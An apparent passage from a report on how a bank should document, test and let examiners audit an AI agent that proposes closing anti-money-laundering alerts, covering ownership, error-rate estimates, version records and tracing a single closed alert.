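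Each agent should have one person as its owner. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* suggests asking whether a bank could name the individual accountable for each agent in its critical work "without making a phone call first". Someone other than the owner should run the tests. U.S. Bank lacked this separation.

Together, the test and review results give an estimate of how many reportable alerts would be wrongly closed. An error rate just under 0.5% would mean almost 400 wrong proposals a year. If reviewers catch 70% of them, about 120 reportable alerts would still be closed, or 3% of all reportable alerts. The catch rate is rough because it comes from only fifty planted errors, and at the low end of the plausible range about 175 would get through. The file should state these figures beside the share that staff missed before the bank introduced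 the agent, so that an examiner can tell whether 3% is an improvement.

The file should also record what the bank does not know, such as how often the agent is wrong about trade-based laundering. An examiner is likely to find that gap anyway, and the bank is in a better position if it has already noticed the gap and limited the agent's work because of it.

Every item in the file needs a date and a version number. If the supplier has changed the model since the last test, presenting the old results as current is worse than leaving the entry blank. Hsu and colleagues propose approvals that expire, which help to prevent this mistake.

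Copies of the file may go to directors, auditors or the supplier, so it should contain no customer details and nothing that reveals a SAR. The bank can keep individual cases in a restricted annex and show them to the examiner separately.

The examiner may then choose one closed alert and ask the bank to retrace it. Suppose the examiner picks the importer's alert, which the agent proposed to close after receiving her market receipts, insurance policy and invoices. The bank should be able to produce the version of the agent that handled the alert, the log of its searches, the documents it relied on, and the name of the reviewer who approved the closure, along with how long the reviewer spent and the reason they gave. It should also be able to show whether anyone confirmed the receipts with the market's operator. If nobody did, the examiner has learned that the reviewer approved the closure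 without that check, which the summary figures did not show.
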